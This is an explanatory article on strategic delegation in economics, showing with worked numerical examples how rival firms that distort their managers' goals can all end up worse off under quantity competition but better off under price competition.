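# Mutual delegation races: how rivals who distort their agents' goals can all end up worse off

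## Why send an agent who wants something different

Strategic delegation means giving a decision to someone whose goals differ from one's own in order to influence a rival. In the standard case, an owner who cares only about profit pays a manager partly for sales, for instance with a bonus on each unit sold. The manager then produces more than the owner would have. A competitor that knows about the bonus expects this and cuts its own output, so the owner can earn more profit than with a manager who pursued only profit. But if the competitor's owner does the same, both firms overproduce, and both can earn less than if neither had rewarded sales.

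Some firms do pay managers this way. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, found that General Motors tied annual bonuses for 2003 to market share as well as net income, and that Merrill Lynch counted market share towards executive pay in a programme meant to maximise shareholder value. Boards can have other reasons for such clauses, so the contracts alone do not show whether they were written to influence a rival. The theory explains why an owner might want such a clause even without those other reasons.

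The owner is a principal, the party whose interests are at stake, and the manager is an agent, who acts for the principal. Other examples are a government and the exporter it subsidises, a client and a negotiator, and a user and an AI system. A distortion is a deliberate difference between the principal's own objective and the one the principal gives the agent. To judge whether a distortion helped the principal, economists compare the result with direct play, in which principals act for themselves or give their agents undistorted objectives.

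### Where the gain comes from

Suppose two identical firms each sell 5 units and earn a margin of 5 per unit after costs, for a profit of 25 each, and every extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. One owner then gives the manager a bonus of 3 per unit, and that firm's output rises to 7. The rival's most profitable response is to cut its output to 4, which leaves a margin of 4 and gives the owner a profit of 28. The owner gains only because the rival cuts its output. If the rival had stayed at 5, the margin would have fallen to 3 and the owner's profit to 21. Profit would have fallen because 5 was already the most profitable response to a rival making 5.

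Ritz derived the same point more generally. In his model, the only term that moves the owner's preferred contract away from pure profit is the slope of the rival manager's response, which is how much the rival changes its output for each unit the owner's firm adds. If the rival did not react, the owner would pay the manager for profit alone.

The owner could not get the same result by simply announcing an output of 7 without hiring the manager. If the rival cut back to 4, the owner would do better by dropping to 5.5 and earning a little over 30, so a rival who can work this out will not cut back. The manager with the bonus would stay at 7, because that output maximises profit plus bonus when the rival makes 4. The bonus also need not cost the owner anything extra. Ritz assumes that managers compete for jobs, so the owner can lower the fixed part of the salary until total pay is no more than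 the manager could get elsewhere.

### A game in two stages

A best response is the action that serves a player best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing only their own action. In the example, the equilibrium outputs are 5 and 5 under direct play, and 7 and 4 once one manager has the bonus. The example uses quantity (Cournot) competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In price (Bertrand) competition, firms choose prices and customers decide how much to buy.

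A delegation game adds an earlier stage. The principals first choose their agents' objectives, which in the basic model everyone can see, and the agents then play against each other. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, write the manager's objective as

(P − c)q + aq,

where P is the price, c the cost of making a unit, q the quantity and a the bonus per unit. The same expression rearranges to (P − (c − a))q, so the manager behaves exactly as if each unit cost c − a to make. A bonus of 3 has the same effect on the rival as a cost advantage of 3 that the firm does not actually possess. The owner still cares about (P − c)q, with the true cost in it.

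Theorists solve such games by backward induction, which starts with the last moves, finds the best one in each case, and takes those as given when working out the moves before them (Turocy and von Stengel 2003, *Game Theory*). When the managers choose simultaneously, solving the last stage means finding the Nash equilibrium between them. An owner choosing a contract has to do this for every pair of contracts the two owners might write.

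*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) gives a simple example. Firm B has a monopoly, and firm A is deciding whether to enter the market. Entry is profitable for A only if B does not fight. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating than by fighting, though it earns the most if A stays out. If B pursues profit, A enters because it expects B to accommodate. But if B is run by managers who would rather fight than share the market, A stays out, and B keeps its monopoly without having to fight. Vickers concluded that firms that aim for maximum profit do not necessarily earn it.

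### When both owners do it

Suppose that both owners in the quantity example offer the bonus of 3. Each manager makes 6 units, the margin falls to 3, and each firm earns 18. With the earlier figures, that gives four possible outcomes:

| | B's owner pays for profit only | B's owner adds the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A's owner pays for profit only | A earns 25, B earns 25 | A earns 16, B earns 28 |
| A's owner adds the bonus | A earns 28, B earns 16 | A earns 18, B earns 18 |

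If B's owner pays for profit only, A's owner earns 28 with the bonus and 25 without it. If B's owner adds the bonus, A's owner earns 18 by adding it too and 16 otherwise. Each owner earns more by adding the bonus, whatever the other does. So both add it, and each earns 18 instead of the 25 they would each earn if neither did.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners in crime. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does best by defecting alone (28 in the table), second best when both cooperate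 (25), third best when both defect (18), and worst by cooperating alone (16).

In the plain prisoner's dilemma, players need to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Owners in a delegation game must also predict how the two managers will play against each other. The 28 and the 18 are such predictions, and an owner who misjudges the rival's reaction may pay for extra output and gain nothing from it.

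The table also gives each owner only two options, whereas in the full model owners can set any bonus they like, and they still end up worse off. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos note that with straight-line demand and constant costs, every firm in Cournot competition earns less with delegation than without it. A delegation race is a delegation game in which each principal gains by distorting its agent's goals, but all are worse off when all do so.

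### Schelling's delegates and the theory of the firm

The idea that a delegate can serve as a commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "weakness is often strength", because when one side visibly cannot give way, the other has to if it wants a deal. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer merely insists on paying $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe that is the limit. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller can only take the offer or leave it.

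Besides agents bound by fixed instructions, Schelling described agents with incentives of their own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to sue more convincingly than a motorist settling a claim out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling also recognized that both parties might be able to use such tactics, and that they risked stalemate if one side took a position beyond what the other could concede.

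Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice.

Schelling (1960) went further in *The Strategy of Conflict*, arguing that it can be rational to choose an irrational agent. His examples were the thugs who collect extortion money and the military commander "of known motivation", who will carry out a threat that has failed even when their employer would be reluctant to. He also gave a small numerical game in which the rival first picks a column and the principal's side then picks a row.

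| | Rival picks I | Rival picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply i | Principal 5, rival 3, delegate 2 | Principal 0, rival 2, delegate 1 |
| Reply ii | Principal 0, rival 4, delegate 1 | Principal 1, rival 5, delegate 0 |

A principal who plays in person answers I with i and II with ii, so the rival picks II and gets 5, leaving the principal with 1. Suppose the principal instead irrevocably hands the reply to a delegate with the payoffs shown, who prefers i whatever the rival has done. The rival now gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so the rival picks I and the principal gets 5. If the principal has to fund the delegate's payoff of 2, the principal still keeps 3.

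Only one side has a delegate in that game. When economists brought the idea into the theory of the firm in the 1980s, they let every owner in the market delegate and looked for the equilibrium. In 1985, Vickers used a bonus on quantity, and *Managerial incentives as a strategic variable in duopolistic environment* (Fershtman, 1985) addressed the same subject. Two papers in 1987 used a mix of profit and sales revenue instead, which does not change the basic result under quantity competition.

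In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, which was available as a working paper by 1984, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found that when firms compete on quantity, each owner pays the manager more for an extra unit than that unit adds to profit. Uncertainty about costs at the time of contracting reduces this distortion, and correlation between the two firms' costs increases it. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that when managers compete on quantity, firms behave more as they would under perfect competition, where profits are thin.

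### How this differs from the ordinary principal-agent problem

Most economic writing on principals and agents treats the agent's different goals as a problem. A manager may want to work less hard than the owner is paying for, and the owner cannot watch everything the manager does. A good contract narrows the gap between their interests. Bengt Holmström showed in the late 1970s how a principal should design such a contract, and he shared the 2016 economics prize with Oliver Hart for this work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016) described such contracts as a way to get people to cooperate when their interests might be opposed. Political scientists have a similar rule of thumb, called the ally principle, that a principal should delegate to agents with similar goals.

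In strategic delegation, the owner could have a loyal manager who hides nothing, but chooses to have one who wants something different. The reason for this choice is the rival. Without a competitor, an owner would still have to worry about a lazy manager but would have no strategic reason to pay for unprofitable sales.

Real contracts may have to deal with both problems. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who must use the same contract to motivate an intermediary and to gain an advantage over the buyer. A sales bonus could similarly be meant to make a manager work harder, to make a competitor back off, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the contract's wording.

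Strategic delegation does not always end in a race. Fershtman and Judd found that owners also distort their managers' incentives under price competition, but in a way that makes the managers compete less aggressively. In Sklivas's model, this moves the outcome closer to collusion and raises profits. In both kinds of market, each owner gains by sending a manager who wants something other than profit, but this leaves all the owners poorer only under quantity competition.

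## How two firms competing on quantity both lose

If two profit-seeking owners could set any bonus they liked, each would arrive at the bonus of 3 in the opening example. We can see how they get there in a larger version of the same market, which Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) built for a laboratory test in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*. Two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 60 minus their total output. Each owner pays a manager as if every unit sold earned an extra k on top of the price. Outputs are four times and profits sixteen times as large as in the opening example, but the two markets are otherwise identical.

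### What the managers produce

Manager 1 chooses the output q₁ that maximises

(60 − q₁ − q₂ + k₁)q₁.

An extra unit brings in the price plus the bonus, but it also takes 1 off the price of all the q₁ units the firm is already selling. The manager keeps expanding until the two effects balance, which happens when output equals the price plus the bonus. Written in terms of the rival's output, that rule is

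q₁ = (60 + k₁ − q₂)/2.

So the manager cuts one unit for every two that the rival adds, and a bonus shifts the whole rule upwards. Manager 2 follows the same rule with the labels swapped. Solving the two together gives the Nash equilibrium between the managers:

q₁ = (60 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3 and q₂ = (60 + 2k₂ − k₁)/3.

If owner 1 raises the bonus by 3, firm 1 makes 2 more units and firm 2 makes 1 fewer, so total output rises by 1 and the price falls by 1. With bonuses k₁ and k₂, the price is (60 − k₁ − k₂)/3.

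Under direct play both bonuses are zero, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 20 and each owner earns 400. If the owners could make a binding agreement to produce 15 units each, the price would be 30 and each would earn 450. Ordinary competition therefore costs each owner 50 before anyone distorts a manager's incentives. The agreement would have to be binding because a firm whose rival makes 15 units earns most by making 22.5.

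### What the owners choose

The owner's profit is the price times the output, without the bonus, since the owner can take the bonus back out of the manager's fixed salary:

profit₁ = (60 − k₁ − k₂)/3 × (60 + 2k₁ − k₂)/3.

Each extra 1 of bonus adds two-thirds of a unit to the firm's output and takes one-third off the price. The owner should stop raising the bonus when the revenue from the added output equals the revenue lost through the lower price, which happens when output is twice the price. This gives

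k₁ = 15 − k₂/4.

If owner 2 pays for profit alone, owner 1's best bonus is therefore 15. Firm 1 then makes 30 units and firm 2 makes 15, the price is 15, and their profits are 450 and 225. Owner 1 earns as much as under the binding agreement, but at owner 2's expense.

Owner 2's best response to a bonus of 15 is a bonus of 11.25, which raises owner 2's profit from 225 to about 253 and cuts owner 1's from 450 to about 295. Owner 1 would then do better with a bonus of about 12.2. If the owners kept reasoning this way, their bonuses would converge on 12, the only bonus that is a best response to itself. At that point each firm makes 24 units, the price is 12, and each owner earns 288, which is 28% less than under direct play.

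Any two equally efficient firms with straight-line demand and constant unit costs lose the same 28% of their profits, even if the figure of 60 changes or costs are above zero. In this example, total output rises by only a fifth, from 40 to 48, but that cuts the price by 40%.

An owner also cannot avoid the loss by refusing to offer a bonus. The owner's best bonus falls by only 1 for every 4 that the rival's bonus rises, so it would reach zero only if the rival offered 60. The table shows each owner's profit when the only choices are no bonus and a bonus of 12.

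| | Owner 2 pays no bonus | Owner 2 pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 pays no bonus | Owner 1 earns 400, owner 2 earns 400 | Owner 1 earns 256, owner 2 earns 448 |
| Owner 1 pays 12 | Owner 1 earns 448, owner 2 earns 256 | Owner 1 earns 288, owner 2 earns 288 |

As in the smaller example, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A bonus raises an owner's profit from 400 to 448 if the rival has none and from 256 to 288 if the rival has one, but when both owners use bonuses, each earns 288 instead of 400. *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, by Fanti, Gori and Sodini, describes this as the cornerstone result of research on managerial delegation. Some economists call it the profit-maximisation paradox, because owners who want the highest profit tell their managers to pursue something else.

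### Why one owner can lead but two cannot

When only one owner distorts its manager's goal, the firms produce 30 and 15 units. Economists already knew this outcome from an older model without managers. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the leader, commits to an output first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. With the numbers used here, if the leader produces q₁, the follower's most profitable output is (60 − q₁)/2. The price is then also (60 − q₁)/2, and the leader's profit is highest at 30 units. The follower produces 15, and the profits are 450 and 225, the same as when one owner offers a bonus of 15.

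Huck and colleagues point out that an owner can change the bonus to make the manager respond in any way the owner likes, and can therefore select any pair of outputs in which the rival is making its best response. A Stackelberg leader selects from the same set of pairs, so the owner and the leader pick the same one. The two managers still choose their outputs simultaneously, but the owner gets the leader's profit because the contract is set before either output.

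For this to work, the rival must be able to respond by cutting its output. Huck and colleagues show that delegation could not change the outcome if each firm had only two possible outputs and the game had a single equilibrium. Suppose both firms make the lower output in that equilibrium, and one owner considers committing to the higher one. If the rival's best response were still the lower output, the commitment would not change what the rival does, and the owner would gain nothing. If the rival's best response were the higher output, both firms making the higher output would be a second equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption. Each firm therefore needs at least three possible outputs, and the laboratory version had four: 16, 20, 24 and 28.

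The contract can even be worth more than moving first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied managers who choose their outputs in turn, after the owners have set the bonuses. The owner of the firm that produces first offers no bonus, since moving first is already a commitment. The other owner does offer one. In the market with a price of 60 minus output, that bonus is 20, and it reverses the usual result. The first firm makes 20 units and earns 200, while the second makes 30 and earns 300. The first manager has to produce less, knowing that the second will produce a lot.

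Both owners are trying to lead, but they cannot both earn the leader's profit, because that requires the other firm to follow. If both firms made 30 units, the price would be zero. Delegation does not raise output that far, but each owner now faces a rival manager who is willing to produce more. A manager with a bonus of 12 responds to q₁ by making (72 − q₁)/2 units, which is 6 more than a manager who cares only about profit would make. Against such a rival, firm 1's most profitable output is 24 rather than 30, and the same is true for firm 2.

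Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, showed that the comparison with Stackelberg holds for any number of profit-only rivals and for goods that are only partial substitutes, but only when a single firm delegates. If two firms both try to move first, they move at the same time and make 20 units each, as in direct play. If both instead distort their agents' goals, they make 24 units each and earn less.

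One firm may still come out ahead if the two are very unequal. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, found that when owners hire managers who exaggerate how distinctive their product is, a firm with a large enough quality advantage can earn more than if neither owner did so, provided the products are close substitutes. A cost advantage works similarly with sales bonuses. Suppose firm 2 has to pay 15 for each unit it makes, while firm 1 still pays nothing. Under direct play, firm 1 earns 625 and firm 2 earns 100. When both owners set their best bonuses, firm 1's profit rises to 648 and firm 2's drops to 18. The weaker firm's bonus is so small that the stronger firm leads almost as if it were the only one distorting. With a smaller cost gap, such as 10, both firms lose.

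### From two firms to many

A third firm makes the loss larger. In the next table, the price is still 60 minus total output, and there are three firms with zero costs. The rows differ in how many owners use a bonus, and those owners set the best one they can.

| Owners using a bonus | Bonus | Profit of each owner using it | Profit of each owner not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 225 |
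| One | 20 | 300 | 100 |
| Two | 15 | 169 | 56 |
| Three | 12 | 108 | – |

The first owner to distort its agent's goal gains 75. Once a second owner does the same, both earn less than the 225 they started with, and the third, who has not, earns only 56. The third can do better by adding a bonus too, and then all three earn 108. This agrees with Scrimitore's more general finding that each additional delegating firm lowers the profits of both delegating and non-delegating firms and narrows the gap between them.

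For any number of firms n, the managers' rule is the same as before: each makes an output equal to the price plus the bonus. An extra 1 of bonus now lowers the price by 1/(n + 1) and raises the firm's own output by n/(n + 1). The owner therefore stops when output is n times the price, which means a bonus of (n − 1) times the price. Adding up the outputs of n such firms gives

price = 60/(n² + 1).

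The price is 60/(n + 1) under direct play and 60/(n² + 1) under delegation, so n firms with distorted managers charge the same price as n² firms without them. For example, two firms with distorted managers charge the same price as four without them, and ten charge the same as a hundred. This is an exact version of Sklivas's result that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition.

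| Firms | Price in direct play | Price when all distort | Profit each in direct play | Profit each when all distort | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 400 | 288 | 28% |
| 3 | 15 | 6 | 225 | 108 | 52% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 | 100 | 26.6 | 73% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 29.8 | 3.5 | 88% |

The share of profit lost rises steeply with the number of firms, although firms in a crowded market had less to lose. The equilibrium bonus is 12 for two or three firms, then falls to about 9 for five and about 5 for ten. The same formula gives a monopolist a bonus of zero. The smaller distortions in crowded markets destroy a larger share of profit because more firms are distorting and margins are thinner.

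The squaring of n also appears in a market without managers. Bushnell (2005), in *Oligopoly Equilibria in Electricity Contract Markets*, studied power producers that sell part of their output in advance at a fixed price. A producer that has already sold 12 units no longer loses money on those units when the market price falls, so it expands until its output equals the price plus 12, as a manager with a bonus of 12 does. Bushnell found that one round of publicly known advance sales reduces firms' margins, measured as a share of the price, by as much as squaring the number of firms would. The equilibrium volume of advance sales also equals the equilibrium bonus, so in the two-firm example each firm would sell 12 of its 24 units in advance.

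Bushnell extended a two-firm model from Allaz and Vila's *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*. In that model, both firms sell in advance and end up worse off, though their customers gain. Any public commitment to produce more, such as one made through a manager's contract, can set off the same race.

The exact n² result holds only if unit costs stay constant as output grows. Bushnell found that advance sales have less effect when costs rise with output. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a producer has less reason to expand, however much it has sold in advance, and firms in such a market have thinner margins to lose.

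### Paying for revenue instead of units

In the contract that Fershtman and Judd used, the owner puts a weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue. Revenue is Pq and profit is (P − c)q, where c is the cost of a unit, so the manager maximises

α(P − c)q + (1 − α)Pq = (P − αc)q.

The manager behaves as if each unit cost αc, which is the same as receiving a bonus of (1 − α)c per unit. When costs are known, an owner can get the same output with either contract.

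With zero costs, revenue and profit are the same, so a weight on revenue would change nothing. Suppose instead that a unit costs 20 and the price is 80 minus total output. The margin is still 60 minus output, so the equilibrium bonus is still 12 and the profits are still 288. The owner can produce this result with a revenue contract by setting α, the weight on profit, at 0.4, which makes the manager act as if a unit cost 8. The weights can look odd when costs are low. If a unit cost 10 and the price were 70 minus output, α would have to be −0.2, so the owner would penalize the manager for profit. This second contract looks more extreme but is no more aggressive, because both make the manager act as if a unit cost 12 less than it does.

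The two contracts are no longer equivalent when owners do not yet know their costs. Fershtman and Judd's finding that uncertainty reduces the distortion makes sense because the implied bonus, (1 − α)c, rises with cost. A revenue contract therefore pushes a manager hardest to expand when each unit is most expensive to make, which is when the owner least wants extra output. Suppose each firm's cost is 10 or 30 with equal probability, independently of the other's, and the managers learn both costs before choosing outputs. The weight on profit then rises from 0.4 to about 0.58, so the owners distort less.

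If the two firms' costs are always the same, the weight is 0.56, a slightly larger distortion than with independent costs. This fits the other half of Fershtman and Judd's finding, that correlation makes the distortion larger. An owner gains more from a push to expand when the rival's costs are high, because the rival then makes less and the price is higher. With correlated costs, the rival's costs are high just when the revenue contract pushes the manager hardest to expand. A fixed bonus per unit does not vary with cost, and in the same example it would stay at 12 with or without the uncertainty.

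## Why the direction of distortion depends on how the rival responds

A sales bonus pays off in quantity competition because the rival responds to extra output by cutting its own. When firms compete on price instead, the best response to a price cut is usually to cut too, so an owner who hires an aggressive manager faces a more aggressive rival. The owner does better with a manager who charges more than the owner would, because the rival then raises its price as well. Both owners earn more when both hire such managers.

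### Strategic substitutes and complements

A reaction curve gives a player's best response to each action the other player might take. In the earlier quantity market, where the price is 60 minus total output, the curve slopes downwards because each firm's best response is to make half a unit less for each unit its rival adds. In 1985 the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the term strategic substitutes for actions like these, where a player's best response is to do less when the other does more. If the curve slopes upwards, so that the best response is to do more when the other does more, the actions are strategic complements.

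For an example of complements, take a market from Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*. Two firms sell similar but not identical goods, which cost nothing to make, and each firm chooses its price. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂,

so it loses customers when it raises its own price and gains half as many when the rival raises its price by the same amount. The price that maximises p₁q₁ is

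p₁ = 0.5 + 0.25p₂.

Firm 1 therefore raises its price by 0.25 for every 1 that firm 2 raises its own. When firm 2 charges more, customers switch to firm 1, and a firm gains more from a price rise when it has more customers.

"Substitutes" also has an everyday meaning in economics that is easy to confuse with this one. Two brands of cola are substitute goods because people buy more of one when the other gets more expensive, but their prices are strategic complements.

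Quantities can be complements and prices can be substitutes, depending on demand. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), an earlier working paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, made this point. One of its examples is quantity competition when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price rise always cuts total sales by the same percentage. Suppose the cut is two-thirds of 1%, and two firms with the same costs are producing their equilibrium outputs. If one firm makes slightly more, the price falls, which discourages the other from expanding. But the price also becomes less sensitive to further output, which encourages it to expand. The second effect is stronger here, so the other firm's best response is to add about a third of a unit for each extra unit the first firm makes.

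### A rule for small distortions

The slope of the reaction curve determines whether principals gain or lose when they all distort their agents' goals a little. Suppose two principals are in identical positions and start from direct play. Let r be the slope of each side's reaction curve and m the amount a principal gains from each extra unit of the rival's action, which is negative if the extra unit is harmful. We assume r is between −1 and 1, so each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it.

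Suppose one principal distorts its agent's goal so that the agent's action changes by a small amount d. The rival then changes its action by r × d. The principal's payoff changes for two reasons:

- **Its own side's action has changed.** This costs almost nothing, because the action was already the best response, and payoffs are flat at the top.
- **The rival's action has changed.** This is worth m × r × d.

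The principal therefore gains if d has the same sign as m × r. If the principal is harmed when the rival does more, and the actions are substitutes, both m and r are negative, so the principal wants an agent who does more.

Now suppose both principals do this. Both actions end up higher, or both end up lower, by some amount D with the same sign as d. Each principal's own change still has almost no effect on its payoff, but the rival's matching change alters that payoff by m × D. Since D has the same sign as m × r, m × D has the same sign as m² × r. A square is never negative, so the change in payoff has the same sign as r. Both principals lose if the actions are substitutes and both gain if they are complements, whether the rival's action helps or harms them.

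We can check this in the quantity market, where each firm makes 20 units and earns 400 under direct play. A bonus of 1 for one manager raises that firm's output by two-thirds of a unit. If the rival did not react, the owner would lose 0.44. But the rival cuts its output by a third of a unit, which is worth 6.89 to the owner, so the owner gains 6.44. With a bonus of 0.1, the loss would be about a hundred times smaller, but the gain from the rival's cut would be only about ten times smaller. For small distortions, the rival's reaction therefore determines whether the owner gains or loses. If both managers get the bonus of 1, each firm makes a third of a unit more than under direct play and each owner loses 6.89.

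The rule also covers cases that have nothing to do with competition between firms. Suppose two farms share a drainage ditch, and each sends a worker to clear it. If a farm's worker does x hours and the two workers do T hours in total, the farm's benefit after costs is

12T − T²/2 − x²/2.

When the neighbour works more, the farm benefits and has less need to work itself, so hours are strategic substitutes. Under direct play, each worker does 4 hours and each farm gets 56. If one farm sends a worker who dislikes the job enough to do only 2 hours, the neighbour's worker does 5, and the first farm gets 57.5. But if both farms send such workers, each worker does 3 hours and each farm gets 49.5, so both farms end up worse off even though their agents are lazy rather than aggressive.

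The table gives an example of each combination.

| | More from the rival harms the principal | More from the rival helps the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic substitutes | Agents do more and both principals lose (output with straight-line demand) | Agents do less and both principals lose (hours spent on a shared ditch) |
| Strategic complements | Agents do less and both principals gain (output in the constant-elasticity example) | Agents do more and both principals gain (prices of competing goods) |

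Miller and Pazgal (2002) found the same pattern in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*, where owners choose managers by how much the managers care about beating the rival. Firms become more aggressive and their total profits fall under strategic substitutes, while they become more cooperative and total profits rise under strategic complements.

The rule only works if both sides' actions are measured in the same direction. Suppose we measure firm 1 by how much it produces and firm 2 by how much it holds back. When firm 1 produces more, firm 2 holds back more, so the same quantity game looks like one of strategic complements, although both owners still lose by distorting. *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) shows that reversing how one player's actions are measured always has this effect in a two-player game. With three or more players, it works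 only if they can be divided into two groups with no interaction inside either group, which is impossible for three firms that all compete with one another.

The rule also assumes that the principals are in identical positions and the distortions are small. A firm with a large enough cost advantage can gain even when both owners distort and outputs are substitutes, as happened when one firm paid nothing per unit and its rival paid 15. To find out what happens with large distortions, we have to solve the whole delegation game.

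### When owners choose softer managers

In Miller and Pazgal's market, each price-setting firm charges 0.667 under direct play, sells 0.667 units and earns 0.444. If the two firms could make a binding agreement, each would charge 1 and earn 0.5. The price under direct play is therefore too low to maximize the owners' combined profit.

Suppose each owner can now tell the manager to maximise the firm's own profit plus some fraction of the rival's profit. A positive fraction makes the manager less willing to cut the price, because a price cut takes customers from the rival and the manager counts part of the rival's loss as a cost. In equilibrium each owner chooses a fraction of one-third. Both prices rise to 0.75, each firm sells 0.625 units and each owner earns 0.469.

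If the only choices are a fraction of zero and a fraction of one-third, the owners' profits are as follows.

| | Owner 2 counts own profit only | Owner 2 adds a third of the rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 counts own profit only | Owner 1 earns 0.444, owner 2 earns 0.444 | Owner 1 earns 0.465, owner 2 earns 0.446 |
| Owner 1 adds a third of the rival's profit | Owner 1 earns 0.446, owner 2 earns 0.465 | Owner 1 earns 0.469, owner 2 earns 0.469 |

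In standard price competition between substitute goods, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each owner does better by distorting the manager's goal, whatever the other does. But this is not a delegation race, because both owners end up better off than if neither had distorted.

If one owner softens its manager and the other does nothing, the first owner gains only 0.002 while the second gains 0.020. The softer firm charges more and loses some customers to its rival, which also raises its own price a little. Most of the benefit therefore goes to the rival, whereas in quantity competition the owner who distorts gains at the rival's expense. An owner would still choose the softer manager, because doing so raises its earnings from 0.444 to 0.446, but the incentive is weak if the contract costs anything to set up.

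Paying a manager openly for a competitor's profits could also cause trouble with antitrust authorities. In their 2002 paper, Miller and Pazgal suggest that an owner could instead hire someone who already believes that a healthy industry is essential to a healthy firm. The owner then gets a soft manager without an unusual contract.

Another way to make a manager compete less aggressively is to reward sales less. Fershtman and Judd found that under price competition, owners pay managers less for an extra unit than that unit adds to profit. This is the reverse of a sales bonus, and it makes the manager act as if the product cost more to make than it does. Similarly, when exporters compete on price, their government can have reason to tax them instead of subsidising them.

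### Why price and quantity competition can end in the same place

Now suppose that the same two firms choose outputs instead of prices, with the same customers and the same zero costs. Under direct play, competition is gentler than it was with prices, and each firm makes 0.6 units, charges 0.8 and earns 0.480. When the owners can write contracts that put some weight on the rival's profit, each chooses a weight of minus one-fifth, so the managers gain from hurting the rival and become more aggressive. Each firm's output rises to 0.625, the price drops to 0.75 and each owner earns 0.469, the same as in the delegation game with prices.

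A firm that cuts its price by 0.1 sells 0.1 more units if its rival keeps its price fixed. If the rival instead keeps its output fixed, the rival must lower its own price by 0.05 to keep selling that output, and the first firm sells only 0.075 more units. A price cut is therefore less attractive against a rival that sets quantities, so prices stay higher.

Once owners can choose their managers' goals, they no longer have to take either response as given. In the delegation equilibrium, when the firm cuts its price by 0.1, the rival manager lowers its own price by 0.033, so the firm sells 0.083 more units. The same happens whether the rival manager nominally sets a price or an output.

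| | Extra sales from a price cut of 0.1 | Price | Output of each firm | Profit of each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct play, setting prices | 0.100 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| Delegation, setting either | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| Direct play, setting quantities | 0.075 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.480 |

We can also compare the managers' reaction curves directly. With a weight of one-third on the rival's profit, a price-setting manager at firm 2 follows the rule

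p₂ = 0.5 + p₁/3.

With a weight of minus one-fifth, a quantity-setting manager follows the rule

q₂ = 0.75 − 0.2q₁.

These two rules describe the same behaviour, because we get the second if we use the demand equations to replace the prices in the first with quantities.

Owner 1 wants the most profitable point on this line. If firm 2 follows the rule, firm 1 sells 1.25 − (5/6)p₁ units at a price of p₁. Its profit is a parabola that equals zero at a price of 0 and at a price of 1.5, where firm 1 sells nothing, so profit peaks halfway between those prices, at 0.75. Owner 1 can reach that point by giving its manager the same kind of rule. Owner 2 faces the same problem, so when both owners do this, neither has any reason to change its contract.

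Owners need enough control over their managers for the two forms of competition to produce the same outcome. Miller and Pazgal give two sufficient conditions. First, if a manager follows a reaction curve in the equilibrium of one form of competition, the owner must be able to produce the same curve in the other. Second, given the rival's curve, the owner must be able to reach the same points on it in both forms.

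A weight on the rival's profit meets both conditions because it changes the slope of the manager's reaction curve. For a price-setter, the curve pivots around the point where the rival charges its cost, because the rival then makes no profit and the weight has no effect. For a quantity-setter, it pivots around the point where the rival produces nothing. Only one straight line passes through both points, and managers follow that line in equilibrium.

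A sales bonus moves the reaction curve up or down but cannot change its slope, so it fails the test. If the owners in this market use sales bonuses or penalties instead, prices settle at about 0.727 when firms set prices and 0.737 when they set quantities, with profits of 0.463 and 0.465. Delegation still brings the outcomes of price and quantity competition closer together, but no longer makes them equal.

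Giving owners more control can make the outcome harder to predict. Miller and Pazgal show that if owners can set the height and slope of the reaction curve separately, for example by putting separate weights on their own firm's revenue and the rival's, any combination of positive prices and quantities that fits demand can be an equilibrium. This includes the price of 1 that the firms would agree on if they could. It happens because each owner can choose a curve that makes the desired outcome the other owner's best option. The loss in the quantity game therefore depends on the available contracts as well as on whether the actions are substitutes.

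### How often some distortion pays

The gain from sending an agent with different goals is usually not limited to the particular demand curves and contracts in these examples. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game they consider, and for almost every type of distortion, a player gains from some amount of it as long as the other players do not distort. The distortion could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for social status. The amount that helps may be negative, so if a little altruism is harmful, a little spite will usually help.

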